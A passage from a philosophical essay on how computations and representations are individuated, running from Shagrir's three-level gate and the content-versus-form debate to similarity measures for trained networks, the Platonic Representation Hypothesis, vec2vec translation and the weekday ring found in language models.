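Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function conflict. Medium and high outputs represent oranges and low ones represent apples, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We have to treat the device as an OR gate to explain how it sorts fruit, but as an AND gate to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir infers that content selects the computation at least some of the time. But the arm's movements equally select the computation when they are what we want to explain. The example supports the view that the right grouping depends on what we want to explain, and that content is relevant when we want to explain what the system represents.

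### Refusing to choose

Other defenders of the mechanistic account deny that we need to select a computation. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that the full table of voltages already identifies what the device does. The device takes in and puts out three types of physical unit, which he calls digits, and the table shows how it transforms them. Dewhurst agrees with Shagrir that we cannot say whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate until we assign content to its states. But he regards this as a question about its logical function, not about which computation it performs.

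He treats Sprevak's gate in the same way. Its mirror image is a gate that outputs 0 volts only if both inputs are at 0 volts. With suitable labels, either could serve as an AND gate. But if both were in one system and each received one input of 0 volts and one of 5 volts, the first would output 0 volts and the second 5 volts, so we can tell them apart without labels.

This standard separates systems that we would normally group together. On Dewhurst's view, an adder made of three-level devices and an adder made of two-level gates perform different computations, since only one distinguishes low from medium. He accepts this result and says the two adders share an algorithm rather than a computation. He also sees that his argument might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation, since no two physical systems are exactly alike. He calls this "a serious issue" and is unsure how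 to answer it. One possibility is to let experts decide which physical differences matter, so that voltage counts but temperature does not. He suggests that the differences a processor can detect will limit the choice.

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes a less strict standard, which Shagrir sets out by replacing the voltages with letters. Each input and output of the device is in state A, B or C. Two As give an A, two Cs give a C, and anything else gives a B. A device that used three water pressures could fit the same description, so systems made of different materials can perform the same computation. But a device with three levels still never performs the same computation as one with two. Coelho Mollo thinks this is correct, because the extra level makes the device more versatile.

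Shagrir objects that neither standard fits the way we compare computing systems. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all work as AND gates, and someone later discovers that a few also respond to a third voltage level. Shagrir thinks we would still count the whole batch as computationally equivalent. By the stricter standards, one extra level in a single component is enough to make two sensors computationally different. The problem is worse for analog systems, whose states vary continuously, because we can divide their values in many more ways. The same is true of a hidden unit in a neural network if its activation can take any value in a range.

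Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo can identify the states of a single device without content, but they have more trouble explaining why we should class an adder with other adders. Schneider faced a similar difficulty when she identified a mental symbol by all the rules that govern it.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan still identifies computations by mathematical functions and treats content as a gloss. Shagrir replies in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with the example of a gate that connects two touch sensors to an arm and outputs a high voltage if at least one of its inputs is high. In one arrangement, a touch produces a high voltage and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the other, a touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both are touched. OR explains the arm's behaviour in the first arrangement and AND explains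 it in the second, although the gate is the same. If what the voltages represent determines which function applies, the mathematical function is also partly a gloss.

Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the two arrangements differ causally, in how touch affects the voltages, and that we can describe this difference without saying that the voltages represent anything. She argues that once we know how the gate responds to each voltage, nothing about its computation remains indeterminate. This is a good reply to the touch example, because the wiring alone explains why OR fits one arrangement and AND the other. It is less effective against the three-level device, because we can know exactly how that device responds to every voltage and still not know whether to group medium with low or with high.

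Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, try to settle such cases by looking further from the device than Piccinini does, but still without using content. A teleofunction is what something is for, such as pumping blood in the case of a heart. If the sensor is there to help an animal collect ripe fruit, we would group its voltages by how they contribute to that. Like Bontly's standard of design and history, this gives physical duplicates different computations if they have different functions. Shagrir's general answer to such proposals is that if the function always selects the same grouping as content does, the proposal may have explained what the content consists in, which is no objection to identifying computations by content.

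Others appeal to how scientists explain things. Curtis-Trudel argues in *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022) that a system performs a single computation relative to a labelling scheme, such as "low and medium are 0", and that computational explanations need nothing more. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir compare choosing between computations to the familiar problem of choosing between scientific theories that fit the same evidence. They argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses also give them good reason to prefer one description of what a brain computes. By contrast, Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2026), take indeterminacy to mean that there is no fact about which of several functions a system is computing.

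### How a wall could run a program

The device in Shagrir's example implements two gates. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle argued for the much stronger claim that almost any physical object implements almost any automaton (an abstract machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them). If they were right, calling the mind a computer would not distinguish it from most other physical objects.

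The delivery robot from earlier illustrates the argument. Suppose that over four minutes its memory is empty, then contains K(7), then is empty again, then contains K(7) again, while the warehouse wall warms from 15.1 degrees to 15.2, 15.3 and 15.4. If we map 15.1 and 15.3 degrees to "empty", and 15.2 and 15.4 to "K(7)", the wall goes through the same states as the robot in the same order. We could do this for any program and any object that keeps changing, as long as we wrote the mapping afterwards.

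The usual remedy is to make the mapping stricter. The robot would have erased K(7) if a push at the door had succeeded, but the mapping does not specify what the wall would have done in that case. David Chalmers and others therefore require the mapping to cover how the system would respond to other inputs and to follow the causal connections among its states. Some also require the physical states in a group to resemble each other, which would rule out grouping 15.1 degrees with 15.3 if 15.2 belongs to a different group.

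Shagrir points out that his three-level device passes these tests. Its table covers every possible input, and each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together. So a theorist doesn't need to mention content to deny that walls run programs, but the same tests don't determine whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate.

Piccinini can also exclude the wall because he requires a computing system to have the function of computing, which walls don't have. Dewhurst requires a computing system to have parts that process digits systematically. Shagrir holds that rocks and hurricanes do not compute because their states have no content. But a person could use almost anything to represent something, so Shagrir accepts that every physical system could perform some computation in the right circumstances. This is much weaker than the claim that every system already performs every computation.

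Which mappings to allow is still an open question. Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define a system's computation by maps between how the system changes over time and how an abstract machine does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) ties the choice of mappings to representation. It uses the theory of causal abstraction to say when a simpler causal model fits a physical system, and suggests that what a state represents depends partly on its causal role in the system, and therefore on the algorithm the system implements. If the algorithm also depends on what the states represent, as Shagrir holds, then we can't determine either one before the other.

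### Perception described by its content

Shagrir uses content to choose between formal descriptions. The philosopher Michael Rescorla goes further and argues that some computations operate on states that we identify by content from the start. *The semantic view of computation and the argument from the cognitive science practice* (Calzavarini and Paternoster, 2022) presents his main evidence, which comes from Bayesian models of perception. These models treat perception as assigning probabilities to hypotheses about the world.

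Take the perception of shape from shading. A round patch that is brighter at the top could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose that the visual system treats bumps and dents as equally likely and gives a probability of 0.9 to light coming from above. Bayes' rule then gives:

```
P(bump | shading) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9
```

The system settles on a bump. In this explanation, the states are estimates of shape and light direction, so a psychologist identifies them by what they represent. Rescorla says such models provide no evidence of underlying formal items that the system manipulates without regard to their meaning. He calls mental symbols "semantically permeated" when their content is part of what makes them the symbols they are.

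A defender of formal computation could replace "bump" with h1 and "dent" with h2 without changing the arithmetic, but the new version would no longer explain why someone sees a bump. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke made a similar point in the 1990s, arguing that an account that mentions no content cannot explain how the visual system comes to represent an object as a certain distance away.

Rescorla, Peacocke and Burge all appeal to scientific practice. They argue that because cognitive scientists describe computations in terms of content, content is part of what identifies those computations. Rescorla allows for exceptions, such as some models of how insects navigate.

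Both sides have found support in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Burge points out that Marr describes the states of the visual system as representations of edges and other features of the world. Egan replies that what Marr calls an edge can correspond to a change in depth, lighting, surface orientation or how much light a surface reflects. Some of his other basic items do not correspond to anything in the world that is easy to describe. She thinks Marr identifies the first stage of vision by a mathematical function of the light reaching the eye, which picks out abrupt changes in brightness, and describes it in terms of edges only afterwards.

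A more general objection is that the way scientists talk cannot settle what a computation essentially is. Calzavarini and Paternoster answer that the dispute may be about what form computational explanations in cognitive science should take, in which case scientific practice is relevant. They conclude that this practice supports a weak version of the argument, on which semantic and formal properties jointly identify computations, but not the stronger claim that content identifies them instead of form.

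The weaker conclusion fits the Bayesian example well. The hypothesis about a bump identifies the state whose probability the model calculates, and the rule for combining probabilities identifies what the system does with it. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) also argues for a limited role for content. It applies Egan's own criteria for explanatory relevance and concludes that content contributes to explanations in some areas of cognitive neuroscience.

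### Computation without any content

In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer rejects the requirement that all computing systems process representations, because Turing's machines need no interpretation of their symbols. A simple machine that checks whether a string obeys a grammar is a standard example of a computer, although the string need not represent anything. He says that believing the mind both computes and represents commits someone, at most, to representations in cognitive computation.

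Schweizer then argues that even this is too much. Once a machine runs a program, physical causes account for everything it does, and if the brain is a computer, the same must be true of the brain. He concludes that the computational theory of mind makes content superfluous, at most a convenient gloss that theorists add from outside.

Schweizer replies to Sprevak that the formal procedure alone determines the computation, and that calling it AND or OR is a separate matter of interpretation. This works for a gate with two voltage levels, but it is harder to apply to the three-level device, where there are two possible formal procedures that group the voltages into symbols differently. Schweizer could follow Dewhurst and take the full table as the procedure, but he would then face the same problem as Dewhurst in comparing different systems.

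Shagrir also questions the inference from how programs run to the irrelevance of content. Like Fodor in his reply to Stich, he denies that we must classify processes by form just because they respond only to form. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) go further in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, arguing that because one physical state can realize several formal structures, content can be causally relevant to what people do even if the computation itself is not sensitive to it.

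Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, had already questioned a different premise, that the brain's structural properties do not depend on its surroundings. She sees no good scientific reason to assume this. Many philosophers assume it, and also that the contents of thoughts often do depend on surroundings, so they conclude that those contents cannot cause anything. But if scientists identify some neural structures partly by their relation to the environment, content might depend on those structures and have effects through them. Figdor claims only that the computational theory is compatible with this, and leaves it to empirical research to determine whether it happens.

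### What the computational theory of mind requires

According to the computational theory of mind, the brain implements some pattern of states and transitions, and this pattern explains how people think. The theory also needs conditions on implementation strict enough that a wall does not count as implementing the same pattern.

Someone who identifies internal states by formal structure does not have to believe in a language of thought. Egan accepts that neural networks can compute, and Shagrir argues that no special architecture separates computers from other physical systems. Fodor's methodological solipsism is also optional. Piccinini, Shagrir, and Fresco and his colleagues all hold that a system's surroundings can help determine what it computes, although they disagree about whether content plays any part.

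The theory is also neutral on whether mental states have content. Schweizer accepts the theory but does without content, while Rescorla treats content as part of the computation.

A theorist cannot, without circularity, explain content entirely in terms of computation and also use content to say which computation a system performs. Piccinini raised this objection, as Schneider did for mental symbols. Shagrir answers that a theorist can avoid the circularity by explaining content independently of computation, for example by a causal relation between internal states and things in the world. If Shagrir is right about the three-level device, anyone who hopes to explain meaning by computation will also need an independent account of content.

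## Comparing the internal geometry of trained models, 2008–2026

Researchers who compare trained networks usually apply the geometric standard rather than compare content, as Laakso and Cottrell did when they correlated distances. But geometric similarity has many measures, and two networks that are almost identical by one can be only loosely similar by another.

### Two measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, follows nearly the same steps as Laakso and Cottrell's method. For each of two systems, a researcher makes a table of how much the activity patterns differ between each pair of pictures, then calculates how well the two tables agree.

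The newer method gives her more choices. She can measure the difference between two patterns by straight-line distance or, for example, by one minus their correlation. Raising every unit's activity by the same amount in one pattern can change the straight-line distance but not the correlation. She can also compare the tables by rank correlation, which replaces each entry with its rank from smallest to largest. The score is then 1 whenever both systems rank the pairs of pictures in the same order, even if the sizes of the differences don't match.

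Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in 2019, and it has become a dominant tool for comparing deep networks. It uses inner products instead of distances. To find the inner product of two vectors, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. The linear version of CKA is:

```
X   = activations of the first network, with one row per input
      and one column per unit
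Y   = the same for the second network, with the inputs in the
      same order
      (in both, we first subtract each column's average)
XᵀY = a table with a row for each unit of the first network and
      a column for each unit of the second; each entry multiplies
      the two units' activations on every input and adds them up
XᵀX, YᵀY = the same kind of table within one network
‖M‖ = the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M

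CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)
```

The numerator of CKA is large if units in one network vary together with units in the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Comparing the inner products of pairs of inputs gives the same number, so CKA is high when the pairs with large inner products in one network also have large ones in the other. The networks can have different numbers of units.

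### Four corners of a square

Suppose a network has two units, one for whether a door is locked and one for whether the aisle is lit. Its activation vectors for the four combinations are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and diagonals of about 1.41.

In a second network, the same square is rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to a mixture of lock and light, but all six distances are unchanged, so the networks match perfectly.

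A third network has the original square with the activation of the "locked" unit multiplied by ten. The corners now form a rectangle with sides of 10 and 1 and diagonals of 10.05. The correlation between its distances and those of the square is only 0.50. Linear CKA gives a higher figure:

```
XᵀX has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and 0 elsewhere
YᵀY has 100 and 1
XᵀY has 10 and 1

CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 0.71
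```

The stretched network has lost no information. A probe with a threshold of 5 on the first unit still detects every locked door, and one with a threshold of 0.5 on the second unit still detects every lit aisle. A later layer could cancel the stretch by dividing one of its weights by ten.

The table includes two other measures. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of units in one network that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of units in the other. For each input, the neighbour measure lists the closest inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share.

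| Measure | What it ignores | Square turned | Square stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of straight-line distances | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation of the same distances | Also any change that keeps the distances in order | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.71 |
| Canonical correlation | Any reversible linear change | 1 | 1 |
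| Two nearest neighbours in common | Any change that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 |

These scores are all correct and do not conflict, because each of the five measures leaves out different properties of the same eight vectors. A researcher who decides which properties to leave out is choosing what counts as the same. Shagrir's engineer made the same kind of choice when she grouped medium voltages with low or with high ones.

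The right standard depends on the purpose of the comparison. If we want to know what a later layer could compute from the states with a weighted sum, the stretch makes no difference, so we should use a measure that ignores it. But if random fluctuations shift every activation by about 1, the stretched network's activations still reliably indicate whether a door is locked, while the original network's often don't. A comparison of reliability should therefore count the stretch as a difference.

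Ignoring every linear change can also make a match too easy to find. If a network has at least as many units as the researcher has inputs, a linear map can usually turn its activation vectors into any other set of vectors, including random ones. A perfect linear match is informative only if there are more inputs than units.

### The same distances from different features

Two networks can also have the same geometry for different reasons. Suppose every locked door in a warehouse has a red sign and every unlocked door has a green one. If one network sorts the doors by sign color and another by the position of the bolt, the two could produce exactly the same distances between photographs from this warehouse. A photograph of a locked door with a green sign would distinguish them, because the first network would group it with the unlocked doors and the second with the locked ones.

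Dujmović and colleagues showed in 2022 that this is a practical problem for representational similarity analysis. If features of the test pictures vary together, as the signs and bolts do, systems that provably work differently can get high similarity scores. They also found that the score for the same systems can change with the choice of pictures. Their studies covered computer models and recordings from primate and human cortex.

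A researcher can guard against this by testing pictures in which the features vary independently. But she can do so only for features she has thought of, and a trained network may rely on others. A high score is therefore evidence that two systems arrange the tested inputs alike, and weaker evidence that they would arrange other inputs alike.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which claimed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of things. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and networks trained on either represent that world in increasingly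 similar ways.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) first compared 78 vision models. The comparison used each model's activation vectors for 1,000 photographs of places to find the ten nearest neighbours of every photograph, then calculated how many of these each pair of models had in common. The models were also tested on 19 classification tasks. Those that solved more of the tasks were more similar to one another, while the weak models varied more. Many of the 78 were small networks trained on different sets of artificial images, so the variety among the weak models may partly reflect their training data.

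The second experiment gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Huh and colleagues tested whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. They compared the layers of the two models this way and kept the highest score. Better language models tended to agree more with the vision models.

The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share an average of about 0.1, so the agreement was well above chance. The paper leaves open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference between the models.

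"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. But models can't fully converge if their data contain different information. A belief in freedom of speech is easy to state in a caption but hard to show in a photograph, and no caption fully describes a solar eclipse. In one test, representations of captions and images agreed better when the captions were more detailed, as we would expect if missing information limits agreement.

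Model stitching provides further evidence. Researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a simple trained map between them. If the combined network still performs well, the later layers can use the other network's states. Stitching therefore tests part of a state's computational role, which comparing distances alone does not. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies stitching to networks that predict how a scene will change. It reports that a simple map preserved planning performance for several pairs of high-quality models, with limits that depended on the models' architecture.

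Even if convergence is real, it is unclear what the models are converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Whether those structures represent reality depends on what gives them their content, which similarity scores don't measure.

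### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models could get higher scores simply because they are larger.

The linear CKA expected by chance depends on the number of units in a layer. If two networks produce independent random vectors, their linear CKA averages about 0.5 when each network has as many units as there are inputs, and almost 0.9 when each has eight times as many. A wider model can therefore seem more similar to every other model. Nearest-neighbour scores hardly have this problem. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

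The second depends on the number of layers. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the highest score, deeper models give more chances for a high score to occur by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the similarity. They repeated this hundreds of times and set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

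```
calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)
                   or 0, if the raw score is below the threshold
```

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When they reported the best match among many layers, they also took the best match from each shuffle, so the threshold accounted for the search across layers.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, following the design of the 2024 study. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA with its own mathematical correction for chance.

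| Similarity measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Ten nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hundred nearest neighbours in common | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Better models still tended to agree more with each other on local measures, but this tendency weakened or disappeared on global measures, which compare all pairs of inputs. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern, at least for the larger video models.

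All 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, but the calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows as models improve. The language models came from three older families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, so the result may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between very close points, the similarity between models fell to chance. The models placed the same inputs near each other, but not at matching distances. The paper therefore proposes an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*.

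The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same global geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true. It fits the original evidence well. Huh and colleagues had relied on nearest neighbours because their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. They defended the choice by arguing that exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

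If networks share only their neighbourhoods, this substantially limits how well we can identify states by their geometry. We can say that a state in one model has the same nearest neighbours as a state in another, but not that it has the same place in the whole space. The square and the stretched rectangle, for example, have the same neighbourhoods but differ in the distances between their points.

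### Translation without matching examples

All the measures so far, like Laakso and Cottrell's, need a record of which vector in one network goes with which in the other. But if two patterns are similar enough, the geometry alone might reveal the pairing.

In both the Leeds and Lyon door networks, for example, the three distances are 1, 3 and about 3.2. Someone who had lost the labels could still find "locked" in each network, because it is the only point that belongs to both of the shorter distances. This would not work with the unit square, which can be matched to itself in eight ways without changing any distance.

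A text-embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors. One model's embeddings can't be used directly with another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate between two models' embeddings without any examples of the same passage embedded by both.

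For each pair of models, they took a million passages for one model and a different million for the other, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Vec2vec converts both sets of embeddings to a shared space and from there to either model's own space. Its training has four main aims:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should be unable to do so.
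- An embedding converted to the shared space and back should stay nearly the same.
- So should an embedding translated into the other model's space and back again.
- The relations between pairs of embeddings should survive translation.

The researchers then tested vec2vec on passages for which they had embeddings from both models. They translated an embedding and checked whether the correct one was the closest of 8,192 candidates. Five models gave 20 combinations of source and target. In six of these, between models built on the same underlying network, the correct embedding was the closest in at least 99 per cent of cases even without translation. The other 14 are the real test, because untranslated embeddings almost never matched. In these, vec2vec found the correct embedding in 82 to 100 per cent of cases.

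The translations were close but not exact. The average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 20 combinations, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in the same direction. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

A translation between two models' embeddings can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. When translating from a model called GTR to one called E5, vec2vec found the correct embedding for 84 per cent of passages like those it had trained on, 53 per cent of tweets and 1 per cent of medical records. For some other pairs of models, its accuracy on the medical records was still 100 per cent.

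*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler method, in which the use of structure is easier to see. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, calculates the similarity between every two cluster centres, and looks for the pairing of clusters across the models that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. It then uses each passage's position relative to the paired centres to find likely matches in the other model, and fits a linear map that is close to a rotation to these matches. Finally, it improves the map by repeatedly translating the embeddings and matching them again. Dar reports results as good as vec2vec's or better, using about 60,000 embeddings instead of two million and an ordinary processor.

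If a near-rotation works this well, the two spaces must have similar distances overall, not just similar neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the calibrated results, because Jha and colleagues claim only that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data have a common structure. Text-embedding models meet that condition, but a vision model and a language model don't.

These methods answer one objection to the geometric standard by showing that it can sometimes identify corresponding states without information about what caused them. They still rely on both sets of texts coming from similar sources, and they don't interpret the states they match. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models could converge on the same distinction even if people have no adequate concept for it.

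### What training leaves open

A representation is identifiable up to some kind of change if only changes of that kind are compatible with what the network has learned. The last hidden layer is identifiable up to a linear map in many networks, including ordinary language models, which give a probability to each possible next word.

Such a network multiplies the last hidden activation vector by a set of weights for each possible answer. If we stretch the hidden activations tenfold along one axis and divide the corresponding weights by ten, every output stays the same. The square and the rectangle could therefore belong to networks that behave identically on every input.

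Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, linear changes are the only ones possible. The main step is short:

```
f(x) = last hidden activation vector on input x
g(y) = the network's weights for answer y
P(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

For any answer y and a fixed reference answer r:
log P(y | x) − log P(r | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(r))
```

Suppose a second network with the same number of hidden units gives exactly the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so the right-hand sides are also equal. If enough answers have weight vectors that point in sufficiently different directions, we get one equation for each hidden unit. We can solve these equations to calculate the first network's activation vector from the second's, using the same linear map for every input.

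The result depends on the probabilities being exactly equal. A hidden unit whose weights are close to zero for every answer hardly affects the output. It could respond to the light in one network and the time of day in another, and the two networks' probabilities would still be almost the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that networks with very similar output probabilities can have dissimilar representations. Real networks trained separately have very similar probabilities at best, so their representations may also be dissimilar.

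Huh and colleagues derive a stronger result for an idealized world in which a network learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the network's best solution, the inner product of two observations' vectors equals, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. If two things each occur in 10 per cent of moments, chance predicts that they will occur together in 1 per cent. If they actually do so in 5 per cent, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. These frequencies depend only on the world, so a network trained on images and another trained on descriptions would learn the same distances.

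But the argument assumes that every event produces exactly one image and one description, and that no two events share either. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, so the derivation explains why convergence might happen under favourable conditions, but it can't show that existing models meet them.

Neither result explains why neighbourhoods in particular should match. A linear map can change which points are neighbours. The point (1, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than (0, 2) is, but stretching the horizontal axis tenfold makes (0, 2) the closer one. Two networks with identical outputs could therefore have different neighbourhoods. For Gröger and colleagues, the main open question is why local agreement survives without global agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain this, because activation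 vectors also depend on the inputs researchers choose.

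## Whether structure settles what a state represents or how it feels

Methods such as vec2vec can match the states of two models by their geometry alone. This suggests the stronger claim that, if a system's states have enough relations to one another, only one assignment of contents may fit them. Anyone who knew the whole structure could then work out what each state represents, and the contrast between form and content would disappear. Some philosophers and neuroscientists similarly hold that seeing red feels the way it does because of how red resembles and differs from the other colours. Symmetrical structures pose a problem for both claims.

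### The weekday ring

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. When the researchers projected the activation vectors onto a suitable plane, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon.

Two of the models, Mistral and Llama, use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. Engels and colleagues replaced a model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as copying the whole layer from a run with that day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only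 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

Suppose an engineer finds such a ring with seven evenly spaced points and no labels. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven points. If she knows that neighbouring points stand for consecutive days, 14 remain, because she can put Monday at any of the seven points and run the week in either direction. These 14 assignments correspond to the ring's 14 symmetries, which are the seven rotations (counting the one that moves nothing), each with or without a reflection. Every symmetry preserves all 21 distances between the points, so she can't work out from the distances which point is Monday.

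The symmetry seems to come from language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces a circle in word-embedding models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to many other kinds of symmetry. If people wrote about all seven days in exactly the same way, more text of the same kind would not settle which point in a model's representation stands for which day.

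### Two ways to break the tie

Real rings are less regular. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured the angles between consecutive days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they ranged from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees. Even spacing would make every angle 51.43 degrees. Because seven is prime, any unevenness rules out every rotation as a symmetry except the one that moves nothing, and leaves at most one reflection.

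Uneven spacing lets the engineer tell the points apart, but she still has to find out which is Monday. She can describe one as the point just before the widest gap, and a second, labelled network might show that this point is Friday, provided that the spacing is uneven in the same way in both networks. She could also use vectors outside the ring, such as a vector for "weekend" that might lie close to two neighbouring points, but then she would have to identify that vector.

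A quicker remedy is to use the network's inputs and outputs. The engineer can type "Monday" and see which point the network moves to, or set the network to a point and see which day it outputs. This method is still formal, because we can specify that a state leads to a certain string of letters without saying what the string means. But it is no longer purely geometric, and is closer to Stich's fat syntax, which includes a state's connections with stimuli and behaviour.

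The letters identify a word but not the day it stands for. An English-speaking country could shift the name of every day by one, so that its people call Sunday "Monday", and shift its working week to match. Its newspapers could then read exactly like ours. A network trained on them could be a duplicate of one trained on our newspapers, with the same ring and the same links to letters, but its "Monday" state would represent Sunday. This is another Twin Earth case. A causal link to the days themselves would separate the two networks, but because that link is a wide property, anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that a system's internal structure fixes its content.

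The ring's shape can also suggest contents that the network doesn't use. It is natural to read the points between Monday and Tuesday on the ring as times of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's state towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

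Gupta and colleagues also gave Llama sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its state halfway to a neighbouring day. The hour it predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, whereas an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left open which of two days it meant, the state moved inwards from one of the days towards the centre, so the points between days did not represent uncertainty about the day either. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, though they caution that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

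### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. If we list any seven coffee mugs in some order, and call two mugs neighbours when they are next to each other on the list or at its two ends, the mugs form a ring under this relation. We therefore learn almost nothing from the bare claim that some relation arranges certain things in a ring, except how many things there are. The mapping that made a warehouse wall run a robot's program depended on the same freedom to define relations.

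The objection has less force against the network's half of the match, because an engineer measures the distances between activation vectors and can't choose them freely. It is harder to answer for the things the network represents. A ring of twelve points fits the months of the year, but it also fits the twelve keys in the circle of fifths, which Storan and colleagues show emerges in learned representations of musical chords. To say that a ring represents months because the months form a ring, we must already have chosen months and the relation of following one another, and the ring's structure doesn't determine that choice.

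### Ten digits without labels

Structure can do more if we start with a short list of possible contents. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measures how far it narrows such a list. The measure is the conditional entropy of the interpretation given the representation:

```
I = the interpretation, R = the representation
p(i) = probability of interpretation i, given a particular R

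Ambiguity for that R = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)
H(I | R) = the average of this over representations
```

If only one interpretation is possible, the ambiguity is 0. For a single point on an evenly spaced weekday ring, all seven days are equally likely, so the ambiguity is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, the same as if we had never seen the ring.

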